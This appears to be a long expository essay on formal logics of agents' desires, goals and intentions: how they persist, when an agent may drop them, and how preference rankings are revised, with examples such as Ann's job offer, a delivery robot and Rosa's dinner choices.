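Here c means "this conversation is going on". If an agent desires something at some point in the conversation, she desires it until the conversation ends, and afterwards she may desire anything. The designer has to use a different c for each conversation, because if c meant "Ann is talking to the program", any desire Ann had in Monday's conversation would have to come back in Friday's.

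A short interval makes change less likely but does not rule it out. Swedish drivers on the road that morning had to stop at 4.50, cross to the other side and wait until 5.00, so the whole change took ten minutes. Desires can change just as fast, particularly when people are upset. Adam and Longin (2007), in *Endowing Emotional Agents with Coping Strategies*, take from cognitive psychology the view that appraisal, which triggers emotions, is inseparable from coping, by which people deal with them. If Ann had still wanted the job on Friday, she might have coped with the refusal by giving up the desire within a minute. The short-interval defence is therefore weakest for conversations in which somebody receives bad news, which a logic of emotions ought to handle well.

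One can also defend the axioms by taking Des_i to stand for deep and lasting dispositions. On this reading, Ann had a basic desire for satisfying work, which she wanted for its own sake, and she had this desire all week. Her desire for the job was derived. It depended on her belief that the job would be satisfying, and it disappeared when she lost that belief.

This is a sensible account of Ann, but it does not fit the way Adam and colleagues use the operator. In one of their examples, a woman is angry with her husband for forgetting to buy groceries, because she wanted vegetables for dinner. They write her desire as Des_w g, where g means there are groceries for dinner. If this desire persists, she has always wanted groceries for dinner and will still want them after she has eaten. In another example, an employee who expects to lose his job is afraid if he would like to keep it, but not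 if he was already thinking of leaving. People usually move from the first state to the second by deciding that they would like to leave, and the axioms make this impossible.

Reserving Des_i for deep desires would also exclude desires that the definitions of emotions require. Ann's hope requires Des_a j, which her desire for satisfying work does not imply. If something is desirable in this logic, its logical consequences are too, but the means of achieving it need not be. The designer would have to add a rule that derives a desire for the job from the desire for satisfying work and the belief that the job would provide it. The derived desire could not be permanent, since it would have to end when the belief ends. The logic would then need a second operator for desires that change, and everyday emotions would mostly depend on that operator.

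### Two ways to repair the logic

The simplest repair is to drop SC15 and add persistence as a premise to the theorems that need it. Ann's week then has a model with six worlds, one for each Monday, Wednesday and Friday on two histories. The firm turns her down on the history "no", which is the actual one, and gives her the job on the history "yes".

| Day | Worlds Ann considers possible | Worlds desirable for Ann | Ann's attitude to the job |
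|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday-no, Monday-yes | Monday-yes | She hopes for it, since she also thinks "yes" more probable |
| Wednesday | Wednesday-no, Wednesday-yes | Wednesday-no, Wednesday-yes | She is indifferent to it |
| Friday | Friday-no | Friday-no, Friday-yes | She knows that she has not got it, and is not disappointed |

Her desires are consistent, because the set of desirable worlds is never empty. She is aware of them, because on each day the set is the same at every world she considers possible. The premise that replaces the axiom, Bel_a (P Des_a j → Des_a j), is false of her on Friday, so the theorem no longer implies that she is disappointed. If she had still wanted the job, the premise would have been true and the theorem would have correctly implied that she was disappointed.

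The agent's builder must do most of the extra work this repair creates. Ann knows by introspection what she wants now, but Ben can infer it from what she wanted yesterday only with a premise that the desire has lasted. If Ann has ten desires and people around her can perform twenty actions, the builder may need two hundred statements that a particular action leaves a particular desire unchanged. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this the frame problem.

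A designer can avoid most of these statements by making each desire persist until a named event occurs:

Des_i φ → (Des_i φ W C_i,φ)

W is the operator "weak until", and C_i,φ is an event that can end i's desire for φ. The formula means that the desire lasts at least until C_i,φ occurs, and forever if it never occurs. In Ann's case, the event would be her hearing about the weekends. When Ben learns that she does not want the job, he can now conclude that either she never wanted it or something has changed her mind. A proof that someone who once hoped for a job is disappointed at not getting it now needs the added assumption that she believes no such event has occurred since she hoped for it.

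The repair requires a richer language. Adam and colleagues left out "until" and "since" to keep their logic simple, although they point out that "since" would allow a more precise definition of relief. One can get part of the way with the operators they have:

(Des_i φ ∧ H ¬C_i,φ) → G (Des_i φ ∨ P C_i,φ)

Under this formula, if the event has not yet occurred, the desire lasts until it does. But after the event, P C_i,φ is true forever, so the formula never again requires the desire to persist, even if the agent regains it. The same would be true of the corresponding formula for ideals, and rules can change more than once. Okinawa, for example, switched to driving on the right in 1945 and back to the left in 1978.

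The event also can't be an action in the 2009 logic, where all actions are intentional and every agent perceives them. Ann did not set out to stop wanting the job, and Ben did not see it happen. The designer therefore has to represent the change with a separate proposition and decide when Ben may assume that it is false. Letting him assume this until he hears otherwise is convenient, but it requires a rule for drawing conclusions that he may later have to withdraw, and the 2009 logic has no such rule.

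Most importantly, the designer must be able to describe the event without mentioning the end of the desire. If C_i,φ means "whatever makes Ann stop wanting the job", the axiom is trivially true of every agent. This problem is easiest to avoid for laws, which usually come into force on a particular date. Habits and moral standards, which Adam and colleagues also count as ideals, can change so gradually that nobody can say when they changed. Some desires end with a clear event, such as a user cancelling a request, but people also stop wanting things for no reason they could name. For such desires, it is safer to state persistence as a premise and to leave it out when there is no evidence for it.

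## Stating when an agent may give up a goal

Nearly twenty years before the 2009 logic of emotions, computer scientists had made goals and intentions last without making them permanent, by stating the conditions under which an agent may give them up. They did not do this for desires. Their rules differ mainly in what those conditions are.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out to make explicit when an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the definition in full, and with the "weak until" operator W it becomes:

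PGoal_i φ = Pref_i Later φ ∧ Bel_i ¬φ ∧ (Pref_i Later φ W (Bel_i φ ∨ Bel_i G ¬φ))

Later φ is short for ¬φ ∧ F φ, meaning that φ is false now but will come true. Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to flat 12, and φ means "the parcel is at flat 12". The clauses then require the following:

- Pref_i Later φ: in every world the robot prefers, the parcel is not there yet but gets there later.
- Bel_i ¬φ: the robot believes that the parcel is not there yet.
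- Pref_i Later φ W (Bel_i φ ∨ Bel_i G ¬φ): the robot keeps this preference at least until it believes that the parcel is there, or that it never will be.

This is a definition, not an axiom, so agents can also have goals that do not persist. A designer can say without contradiction that Ann had the goal of getting the job on Monday, but that it was not persistent because she gave it up on Wednesday while she still thought she might be hired. The drawback is that whether a goal is persistent depends on the future. Two robots could have the same beliefs and preferences this morning, but only one would have a persistent goal if the other will lose interest at noon. A programmer can therefore use the definition to classify a complete history, but not to decide what to store in a robot's memory this morning.

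The agent must drop the goal in the cases the last clause describes, even though the clause reads like a permission, because in Cohen and Levesque's logic an agent prefers whatever it believes. A robot cannot prefer that the parcel arrive later if it believes that the parcel has already arrived or will never arrive.

The belief that ends the goal must be about the present, as a story by the computer scientist Drew McDermott illustrates. Little Nell is in mortal danger, and a rescuer intends to save her. He is confident in his plan, so he believes she will be safe. If this belief were enough to end his intention, he would stay at home and she would die.

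### Goals that depend on a reason

People also give up goals that are neither achieved nor hopeless. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes back to his dormitory at night without his key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but he no longer has a reason to.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, allow for this by letting an agent adopt an intention relative to its other beliefs, intentions or goals. If q is the reason for the goal, the last clause of the definition gets a third alternative:

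Pref_i Later φ W (Bel_i φ ∨ Bel_i G ¬φ ∨ Bel_i ¬q)

For the student, q is "I can't get in through the door". For Ann, it could be "the job would be satisfying". The formula then describes a derived desire that lasts as long as the belief behind it. In Meyer and colleagues' simpler version, the goal may end when some condition becomes true, whether or not the agent notices. Taken literally, this would let the student give up on the wall because somebody had opened a door on the far side of the building.

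The new exit condition permits the student to give up the goal but does not require it. He may still climb the wall after the door has opened, because the definition lets him believe ¬q and still prefer to reach the other side by way of the wall. A designer who wants him to drop the goal once he believes its reason no longer holds needs a further axiom, Bel_i ¬q → ¬Pref_i Later φ.

Meyer and colleagues complain that leaving the condition unspecified makes it hard to prove anything beyond particular cases. As with the event that ends a desire, q must also be something other than the agent's still wanting φ, or the rule is empty.

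### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, put the exit conditions into axioms, so that an agent has a policy for all of its intentions. In their branching time, AF φ means that φ comes true on every branch from here, EF φ means that it comes true on at least one, and A before a bracket means that the bracketed formula holds on every branch. They describe three policies, which they call commitment strategies:

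- Blind: Intend_i AF φ → A(Intend_i AF φ W Bel_i φ)
- Single-minded: Intend_i AF φ → A(Intend_i AF φ W (Bel_i φ ∨ ¬Bel_i EF φ))
- Open-minded: Intend_i AF φ → A(Intend_i AF φ W (Bel_i φ ∨ ¬Goal_i EF φ))

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that success is possible, and an open-minded agent may drop it when success is no longer one of its goals. Taken one at a time, the axioms have these results for the robot with the parcel:

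| What happens on the way to flat 12 | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot believes that it has delivered the parcel | May drop the intention | May drop it | May drop it |
| The lift is dark, and the robot is unsure whether it can still reach the flat | Keeps it | May drop it | May drop it if delivery is no longer a goal |
| The robot learns that a fire has closed the building for good | Keeps it | May drop it | May drop it if delivery is no longer a goal |
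| The customer cancels, and delivery stops being a goal although it is still possible | Keeps it | Keeps it | May drop it |

But Rao and Georgeff combine each strategy with other axioms, two of which change the results:

Intend_i EF φ → Goal_i EF φ

Goal_i EF φ → Bel_i EF φ

An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome is among its goals, and it can have an outcome as a goal only if it believes the outcome is possible. Anything that happens on every branch happens on some branch, so as long as the robot intends to deliver the parcel, it must also have delivery as a goal and believe that it can deliver. In the full system, "keeps it" therefore marks an event that cannot happen, not a robot that carries on regardless. A blindly committed robot cannot come to doubt that the flat is within reach. A single-minded robot that believes it can deliver cannot lose the goal when the customer cancels,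 so a rule about the persistence of intentions makes goals persist as well.

Another axiom, which Rao and Georgeff call "no infinite deferral", requires every intention to end eventually. They use it to prove that a blindly committed agent will come to believe it has succeeded:

Intend_i AF φ → AF Bel_i φ

So if a fire closes the building, the robot will eventually believe, falsely, that it has delivered the parcel. A single-minded agent will reach this belief only if it continues to believe until then that success is possible, and an open-minded agent only if it continues to have success as a goal until then.

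The "no infinite deferral" axiom is also wrong for maintenance goals. A robot that intends to keep its battery charged should not eventually give up that intention, and Rao and Georgeff suggest restricting the axiom to intentions to act. Letting an agent drop a goal once it believes it has achieved it does not suit maintenance goals either, because the robot believes from the start that its battery is charged.

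Rao and Georgeff match Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal with single-minded commitment, and their persistent goal relative to a reason with open-minded commitment, provided in both cases that the agent's beliefs are true. The match is approximate. When the lift is dark, Cohen and Levesque's robot must keep its goal because it does not yet believe that the parcel will never arrive. The single-minded robot may drop its intention at the first serious doubt, and the axioms linking intention to belief force it to. A designer who wants intentions to survive doubt would have to change the exit condition to Bel_i ¬EF φ and also change those axioms.

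Rao and Georgeff find one mixed strategy particularly interesting, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. A robot with this strategy may abandon the delivery if the customer cancels, but once it has decided to take the lift, it does not reconsider the stairs. If the strategy is taken literally, though, the robot will still ride up to the fourth floor after the cancellation, because losing the end is not a reason to drop the means. Making the means relative to the end, as Cohen and Levesque's third exit allows, would solve this.

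### Singh's objections to Cohen and Levesque

In 1992, the computer scientist Munindar Singh raised three objections to Cohen and Levesque's theory. Creel and colleagues answered them in 2007 by amending the theory.

One objection is that persistent goals can come true without the agent doing anything. Suppose a man in Cairo has the persistent goal that it snow in July. He believes that it is snowing only if it is, and he never concludes that it won't. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal forever, so he must eventually give this one up, and he can do so only by coming to believe that it is snowing. So it will snow, even if he does nothing. Rao and Georgeff notice the same defect in their own first theorems, whose proofs never use the axiom that connects intending with acting. They repair it by proving that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it acts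 only on its intentions and keeps its beliefs about what its actions will achieve.

Creel and colleagues instead assume that agents do not put things off forever. Unless the man first comes to believe that snow is impossible, he must eventually believe that he is doing something that will make it snow. If his beliefs of that kind are always correct, he either makes it snow or realises that it is impossible. This seems satisfactory, since the guarantee now depends on his being right about what he is doing at the time.

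Singh also pointed out that, under Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention, nobody could intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. They define the intention to act as a persistent goal of having just done the action, and an agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet achieved. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes he has, so he cannot intend the next stroke. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for their results. The lumberjack wants a deeper cut each time, so each stroke has a different goal.

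The remaining objection concerns an agent with several intentions at once. Suppose the robot has two parcels and decides on the way which to deliver first. Under the original definition, delivering both parcels does not fulfil its intentions unless it believed beforehand that it was about to perform the whole sequence of actions. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, a commitment to bringing something about, from a strong one, which adds the belief that one is now carrying out a plan that will succeed. Only the commitment has exit conditions. The belief can change at any time, so a robot that finds the lift out of order still has its weak intention and can try the stairs.

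### Deriving persistence from the effects of events

Herzig and Longin (2004), in *C&L intention revisited*, argue that Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention is too strong, and identify the conditions under which achievement goals persist. They start by changing what such a goal is:

AGoal_i φ = ¬Bel_i φ ∧ Pref_i F Bel_i φ

The agent does not yet believe φ and prefers to come to believe it. In Cohen and Levesque's definition, the agent instead prefers that φ be true, which allows some odd goals. For example, the robot could have the goal "the parcel is at flat 12 and I don't believe it is". This could come true, but the robot could never believe that it had, so it could never drop the goal as achieved.

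However, Herzig and Longin's new definition excludes some goals that agents act to achieve. Meyer and colleagues describe a general who sends a message and is sure that he will never find out whether it arrived. Under the definition, the message's arrival cannot be one of his achievement goals. Similarly, a woman who bequeaths money to a hospital cannot have the goal that the hospital receive it, although she is trying to bring this about.

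Herzig and Lorini show how persistence follows from a rule about events. After an event, the agent's preferred worlds are the results of that event in the worlds it preferred before. Each preferred world moves one step forward in time, which is what the logic of emotions fails to do with desirable worlds. Let [a]ψ mean that if event a happens, ψ is true afterwards. If the agent's preferred worlds all exclude a, then Pref_i [a]⊥ is true, where ⊥ is a contradiction. The theorem covers every other case:

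(AGoal_i φ ∧ ¬Pref_i [a]⊥) → [a](Bel_i φ ∨ AGoal_i φ)

In words, if a happens in at least one of the worlds the agent prefers, then after a the agent either believes it has achieved its goal or still has the goal. For the robot, the proof goes like this:

1. In every world the robot prefers, it believes at some point that the parcel is at flat 12.
2. It does not believe this yet and is aware that it doesn't, so in each of these worlds the belief is still to come.
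3. If a is the next event in such a world, the belief comes after a.
4. The worlds the robot prefers after a are the results of a in these worlds, so in all of them it believes, then or later, that the parcel is at flat 12.
5. If the robot already believes this after a, it has achieved its goal. If not, both parts of the definition of an achievement goal are true, so it still has the goal.

The robot also cannot regard the goal as hopeless after such an event, since it still prefers worlds in which it succeeds. Because the logic assumes that an agent's own actions always belong to the worlds it prefers, no action of its own can make it lose a goal. This is less strange than it sounds, because an agent in this logic learns from an event only that it has happened, not how it turned out. A robot that presses a lift button, for example, needs a separate observation to find out that the lift is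 broken.

Herzig and Lorini no longer have to write persistence into the definition of a goal or add an unspecified reason for dropping one. The agent reconsiders a goal only when something happens that its preferences had excluded. If it had also believed that the event would not happen, it must revise its beliefs too. But the theorem does not determine which goals the agent has after such an event, and it does not allow a goal to fade without one. Ann can stop wanting the job when she hears about the weekends only if she does not hear about them in any of the worlds she preferred on Monday.

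### One rule for persistence and its exceptions

Another way to state exceptions comes from the situation calculus, a language for describing how actions change the world. In it, do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Raymond Reiter's standard pattern for describing change, applied to goals, is as follows:

Goal(φ, do(a, s)) ↔ Adopt(φ, a, s) ∨ (Goal(φ, s) ∧ ¬Drop(φ, a, s))

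After an action, the agent has the goal φ if and only if the action made it adopt φ, or it had φ already and the action did not make it drop φ. The formula implies a restricted version of each persistence axiom:

(Goal(φ, s) ∧ ¬Drop(φ, a, s)) → Goal(φ, do(a, s))

(¬Goal(φ, s) ∧ ¬Adopt(φ, a, s)) → ¬Goal(φ, do(a, s))

This pattern is a well-known answer to the frame problem. The designer only has to list the actions that change a goal, such as a customer's cancellation, because the "if and only if" implies that no other action changes it. For example, if telling Ann about the weekends is the only listed action that can end her goal, she keeps the goal through every other action.

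Filling in Adopt and Drop one goal at a time can lead to contradictions. A robot whose goal is to deliver a parcel and collect a signature also has the goal of delivering the parcel, so it can't drop the second goal while keeping the first. In the mid-2000s, Steven Shapiro, Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque avoided this by applying the pattern to possible futures instead of to goals. In their theory, when one agent makes a request of another, this removes the futures in which the request isn't carried out from the second agent's preferred futures. Cancelling the request puts them back. As with desirable worlds, a smaller set means more goals, so the part of the rule that puts futures back ends goals.

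KARO also handles commitment one action at a time. It treats dropping a commitment as an action, called uncommit, which an agent can perform only if it no longer intends the plan for any purpose. To intend a plan for a purpose, the agent must know that the plan can achieve the purpose, and that the purpose is desired and not yet achieved. An agent may therefore drop the plan when it succeeds, when it knows of no way to carry the plan out, or when it stops wanting the result. It does not have to drop a hopeless plan. Meyer and colleagues regard this treatment as easier to compute than Cohen and Levesque's, because no formula has to refer to an endless future.

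### New intentions that displace old ones

None of these exit conditions covers the most ordinary reason for cancelling a plan, which is that something else has come up. More recent logics treat intentions like entries in a diary, a view Yoav Shoham proposed in 2009. Each intention is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent will do a at time t. No axiom makes an entry persist, but it stays until a new belief or entry makes the whole set incoherent.

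The definition of coherence therefore determines which intentions survive. Van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, criticise an earlier proposal that required only that each intended action be possible. In their example, a researcher intends to go to a workshop and to the conference after it, but has money for only one. Under the earlier condition, both intentions can be coherent, since she could afford either. Van Zee and Doder require that she be able to carry out all of her intentions on a single course of events, so she must give up one. They also separate beliefs that depend on her intentions, such as the belief that she will be at the conference, from those that do not. When she gives up an intention, she also gives up the beliefs that depend on it.

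In *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to groups whose members have both individual and joint intentions. Suppose two agents each intend to do the same job and are then told that exactly one of them should do it. One must give up the intention, but nothing determines which. The paper's method returns both solutions instead of picking one arbitrarily. Motamed and colleagues prove that a revision method satisfies their rules of rationality exactly when it selects the joint strategies closest to the old intentions, though it may not be possible to rank some strategies against each other by closeness.

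They also show that whether an agent can keep an intention can depend on how far it may rely on others. Alice and Bob are finishing an article, and before they can discuss it, one of them has to prove a theorem and one has to write the introduction. Bob intends to write the introduction now and discuss the article next, and Alice intends to write the proof. Bob's intention is acceptable under weak coherence, which requires only that everybody's intentions can be fulfilled together, but not under strong coherence, because he can't make Alice write the proof. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent has to believe only that success is possible on some branch, so it could keep an intention that strong coherence would exclude.

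In Motamed and colleagues' example, the agent gives up its old intentions to accommodate a new instruction. This makes sense once somebody has decided to accept the instruction, but it doesn't settle whether they should have accepted it. An agent that has merely lost interest in a plan has no new intention to add or constraint to report, so this kind of revision gives it no reason to remove the old intention.

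### How often to reconsider

An exit condition has an effect only if the agent notices that it is true, and checking takes time that the agent could spend acting. The robot could check after every step whether delivery is still possible and whether something else would be more useful, or it could wait to check until it reaches the flat.

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, describe a simulation for testing such policies. A robot moves around a grid filling holes with tiles while objects appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how much time planning took, and measured the share of available points each agent scored.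 No policy was best in all conditions. Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time replanning, but cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast.

Martha Pollack repeated the comparison a few years later in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer Tileworld where agents also had to refuel and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. A committed agent ignored new options that conflicted with its current plan, unless they seemed important enough to trigger an override. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, and an agent needed one tick to move one square.

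Agents with stronger commitments generally scored higher, although beyond a certain point more commitment made no difference. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, but by no more than about 0.11 on a normalised scale. The difference was statistically clear at the nine rates from 3 to 50, and clearest at 20 (t = 7.0, p < 0.0005). At the slowest rate, 1, scores varied too much to separate the two agents, and at the fastest, 60, both did badly.

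Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects that both grow as the world changes faster. An agent that considers every new option loses more time, because more options appear. But each missed opportunity also matters more, because the agent can complete fewer of its tasks. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, she did not find a rate of change at which the least committed agent performed best. Her override may be part of the reason, since it let even a committed agent respond to an exceptional opportunity.

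Around 2000, Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge also varied how much of the world an agent could observe and how predictable its actions were. They then had agents decide while running whether to reconsider their intentions. In their analysis, an ideal agent deliberates exactly when deliberating would change its intentions, but a real agent can only estimate this from how fast its surroundings change and how long it needs to think.

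These are small, early artificial worlds, and Pollack concludes only that her strategy is worth trying in more complex systems. The experiments provide some evidence for sticking to plans when thinking takes a lot of time, but none for keeping the same desires. A Tileworld agent may abandon one hole for another, but it always wants points, and the experimenters decide what earns them. If an agent stopped caring about tiles halfway through a trial, it would score low even if it then got everything it wanted.

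## Modelling changes in desires and ideals

To model a change of mind, the modeller has to decide whether the agent's beliefs or its basic desires (what it wants for its own sake) have changed. If only the beliefs have changed, the modeller can revise them and work out the agent's goals again. A change in basic desires needs an operation on the desires themselves.

### Changes that follow from new beliefs

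Ann stopped wanting the job when she heard about the weekends. Suppose that the job is worth 10 to her if her weekends are mostly free and −5 if they are not, and that staying where she is has a value of 0. On Monday she thinks free weekends 80 per cent likely, so the job has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

On Wednesday she thinks them only 20 per cent likely, which gives

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2

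Her derived desire for the job has turned into an aversion, although the values 10 and −5 are the same on both days. If p is the probability of free weekends, the job's expected value is 15p − 5, which is positive when p is above one third. A rumour that brought p down to 0.5 would therefore weaken her desire without ending it. Her desire also depends on the alternatives, so if another firm offered her a post worth 5, she would stop wanting this one once p fell below two thirds.

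A change in Ann's basic desires could lead to the same refusal. Suppose she still thinks free weekends are 80 per cent likely, but has grown tired of this kind of work, so that the job is now worth −1 to her even with free weekends. The expected value is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.8. Someone who sees only that Ann has lost interest can't tell whether her beliefs or her basic desires have changed. But if the firm promised her free weekends, she would want the job again if only her beliefs had changed, because it would be worth 10 to her, whereas she would still refuse if she had tired of the work.

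The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri argued in 2007 that a goal rests on several kinds of belief, which matter at different stages on the way to an intention. Some beliefs activate the goal. Others concern whether it is possible and not yet achieved, what the agent would have to give up for it, what it conflicts with, and whether the agent has the skills and means to pursue it. A goal need not disappear when the agent loses one of these beliefs. If Ann wants a job at a firm and learns that it has hired somebody else, she stops pursuing the job but may still wish she had it. If she learns that she lacks a certificate, she may keep the goal and apply a year later. A modeller who follows this account has to record which beliefs support each goal and how they support it.

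At about the same time, Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre worked out what happens to an agent's preferences when it learns a fact. They let the modeller choose how the agent revises its beliefs and how it compares two propositions that are each true in many possible worlds.

In Lorini (2021), *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, each agent ranks the worlds it considers possible in two ways, by plausibility and by desirability. An agent believes whatever is true at all of its most plausible worlds. It has a "realistic preference" for one proposition over another if it prefers that proposition when comparing only its most plausible worlds. Suppose Ann considers three worlds possible, and ranks a job with free weekends as most desirable, then no job, then a job with weekend work. On Monday, her most plausible worlds are the job with free weekends and no job, so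 she realistically prefers getting the job. On Wednesday, her most plausible worlds are the job with weekend work and no job, so she realistically prefers not getting it, even though her desirability ranking has not changed.

This theory needs no numbers, but that makes it less precise. Suppose Ann finds the two kinds of job equally plausible. Lorini defines an optimistic version of the theory, in which agents compare the best cases, and a pessimistic version, in which they compare the worst. Ann wants the job in the optimistic version but not in the pessimistic one. With the numbers above, her expected value at p = 0.5 is 2.5, so she should want the job. If weekend work were worth −15 to her, her expected value would be −2.5, and she should not want it. The two rankings can't represent this difference because the order of the worlds is the same in both cases.

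Lorini assumes that the two rankings are independent, which excludes wishful thinking. He also shows how to relax this assumption, so that an agent who strongly desires something and does not believe the opposite comes to believe it. The modeller's initial choice is then less clear-cut, because a new desire can produce a new belief, which can produce further derived desires.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, replace the ranking of worlds with a list of acceptable outcomes. In their example, Alice would most like to spend Saturday afternoon visiting John. Her second choice is to visit her parents and her third is to watch a film at home:

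saturday ⇒ visit_John ⊙ visit_parents ⊙ watch_movie

The symbol ⊙ can be read as "or, failing that". If Alice learns that John is away, she intends to visit her parents. She also intends to visit them if John is serving a sentence at home and the law allows him no visitors for the first two months, since she does not commit herself to anything she knows the law forbids. Her list stays the same throughout, so once the two months are over, the logic implies that she again intends to visit John, and the modeller does not have to restore the desire. The list applies only on Saturdays, so the rule can last for years while the desires it produces come and go every week. A basic change would be a change to the list, such as moving the film to the top.

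A modeller with some ingenuity can describe almost any change of desire as a change of belief. For example, a woman who takes up gardening at sixty may have wanted pleasant afternoons all her life and only now discovered that gardening provides them. This is a good description if she did discover something. But a modeller who describes every change this way will end up with a single basic desire, such as the desire to enjoy life, which never changes and predicts almost nothing.

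### Reordering possible worlds

In *Dynamic Logic of Preference Upgrade*, van Benthem and Liu (2007) model changes in basic preferences as operations on a ranking of worlds. They write s ≤ t when world t is at least as good for the agent as world s. Their main example is a suggestion. Someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home until a friend says "Let's take a trip!" If she takes the suggestion, she no longer regards staying at home as at least as good as going. For a suggestion that φ, the rule is:

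Remove s ≤ t whenever φ is true at s and false at t.

Her indifference consisted of a link in each direction. The suggestion removes one of these links, so she now prefers the trip.

The same operation has a different effect on somebody who starts with a definite preference. Suppose Rosa ranks four dinners from best to worst: meat in a restaurant, meat at home, a vegetarian meal in a restaurant, a vegetarian meal at home. A friend suggests that they eat vegetarian. If Rosa takes the suggestion, she no longer regards any meat dinner as at least as good as a vegetarian one. But she never regarded a vegetarian dinner as at least as good as one with meat, and the suggestion does not change that. She can still compare two meat dinners or two vegetarian dinners, but she can no longer compare a meat dinner with a vegetarian one.

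A command has to add links, but adding them without removing any can make the ranking incoherent. For example, one could make every vegetarian dinner at least as good as every meat dinner and keep all the old links. Meat at home would then be at least as good as a vegetarian meal at home, which would be at least as good as meat in a restaurant, but meat at home would not be at least as good as meat in a restaurant. Van Benthem and Liu therefore also define an operation that removes some links and adds others. It puts all the φ-worlds above all other worlds and keeps the old order within each group. Lorini calls the same operation radical revision when an agent applies it to its desires.

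He contrasts it with conservative desire revision, which takes the least desirable worlds where φ is false, moves them to the bottom of the ranking, and changes nothing else. Neither operation gives a way of simply losing a desire. For that, a modeller can use natural contraction, one of the operations in Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*. To give up φ, the agent moves the best worlds where φ is false to the top, level with the worlds that were already there. Rosa's dinners then come out like this:

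| Operation | Rosa's ranking afterwards, best first | What all her best dinners have in common |
|---|---|---|
| None | Meat out; meat at home; vegetarian out; vegetarian at home | Meat, restaurant |
| Suggestion to eat vegetarian | Meat out above meat at home, and vegetarian out above vegetarian at home, with no comparison between the two sorts | Restaurant |
| Radical revision with "vegetarian" | Vegetarian out; vegetarian at home; meat out; meat at home | Vegetarian, restaurant |
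| Conservative revision with "vegetarian" | Meat out; vegetarian out; vegetarian at home; meat at home | Meat, restaurant |
| Contraction of "meat" | Meat out and vegetarian out level; meat at home; vegetarian at home | Restaurant |

If Rosa's best dinners are her desirable worlds, the last column lists what is desirable under Des_i. On this definition, conservative revision has not given her a desire for a vegetarian meal. On Lorini's definition it has, because an agent desires φ if φ is false at all of her least desirable worlds. Rosa's least desirable dinner is now meat at home, so she desires a vegetarian meal even though her favourite dinner still has meat in it. This seems a weak sense of "desire", and it also implies that anyone who desires φ desires φ together with anything else. Lorini also defines strong desire, which requires every φ-world to be better than every non-φ-world. Radical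 revision produces a strong desire, but conservative revision may not.

Rosa's preference for restaurants survives all four changes. Radical revision always preserves preferences within each of its two groups, but it overrides every comparison between them. This does little harm with only four dinners. But if the restaurant were on fire in some worlds, Rosa would prefer a vegetarian meal in a burning restaurant to a steak in a safe one. Radical revision therefore can't model a moderate preference for vegetarian food.

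Lorini illustrates radical revision with two autonomous vehicles at a crossroads. Each can stop or continue, and they collide if both continue. Vehicle 1 strongly desires to lose no time and strongly desires to avoid a collision. When it learns that vehicle 2 is an ambulance, it radically revises its desires with "vehicle 2 loses no time". It now prefers the outcome in which it stops and the ambulance continues over all others. It still strongly desires to avoid a collision, but it no longer strongly desires to save its own time.

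But vehicle 1 has learnt a fact, so one could also treat this as a derived change. Perhaps it always wanted patients to reach hospital quickly but did not know that vehicle 2 was carrying one. The choice matters if vehicle 2 turns out to be a delivery van. With a derived desire, vehicle 1 only has to correct its belief to get its old preferences back. After a radical revision, the modeller needs another operation to undo the first. The obvious candidate, a radical revision with "vehicle 2 loses time", would make vehicle 1 prefer a collision to letting the van through, because vehicle 2 loses time in a collision. Contraction would avoid this but would not restore the original order either, so it is safer to store the old ranking.

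Similar problems arise when an agent receives several instructions. Van Benthem and Liu point out that if a suggestion to take a trip is followed by a suggestion not to take it, the two options are left incomparable. With radical revision, the most recent instruction always takes precedence, whoever gave it. They remark that people often resolve such conflicts by ranking the speakers by authority, but their logic does not represent such rankings.

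One way to represent degrees of importance is to derive the ranking of worlds from an ordered list of criteria. *For Better or for Worse* (van Benthem 2008), a survey of this research, describes a method of this kind by Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu. For example, a buyer might compare cars by price, then safety, then comfort. The better of two cars is the one that does better on the first criterion where they differ. Preferences change when the list changes. The buyer may move safety to the top when she has a child, or add fuel consumption at the bottom. Liu proved that putting a new criterion at the top has the same effect on the ranking as a radical revision. A modeller who wants a weaker effect can put the criterion further down, but must specify how far.

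### What the modeller has to supply

These logics determine the agent's preferences after a change, given its preferences before and the operation it performs. For suggestions, the central axiom in van Benthem and Liu is:

⟨♯φ⟩⟨pref⟩ψ ↔ (¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩⟨♯φ⟩ψ) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(φ ∧ ⟨♯φ⟩ψ)

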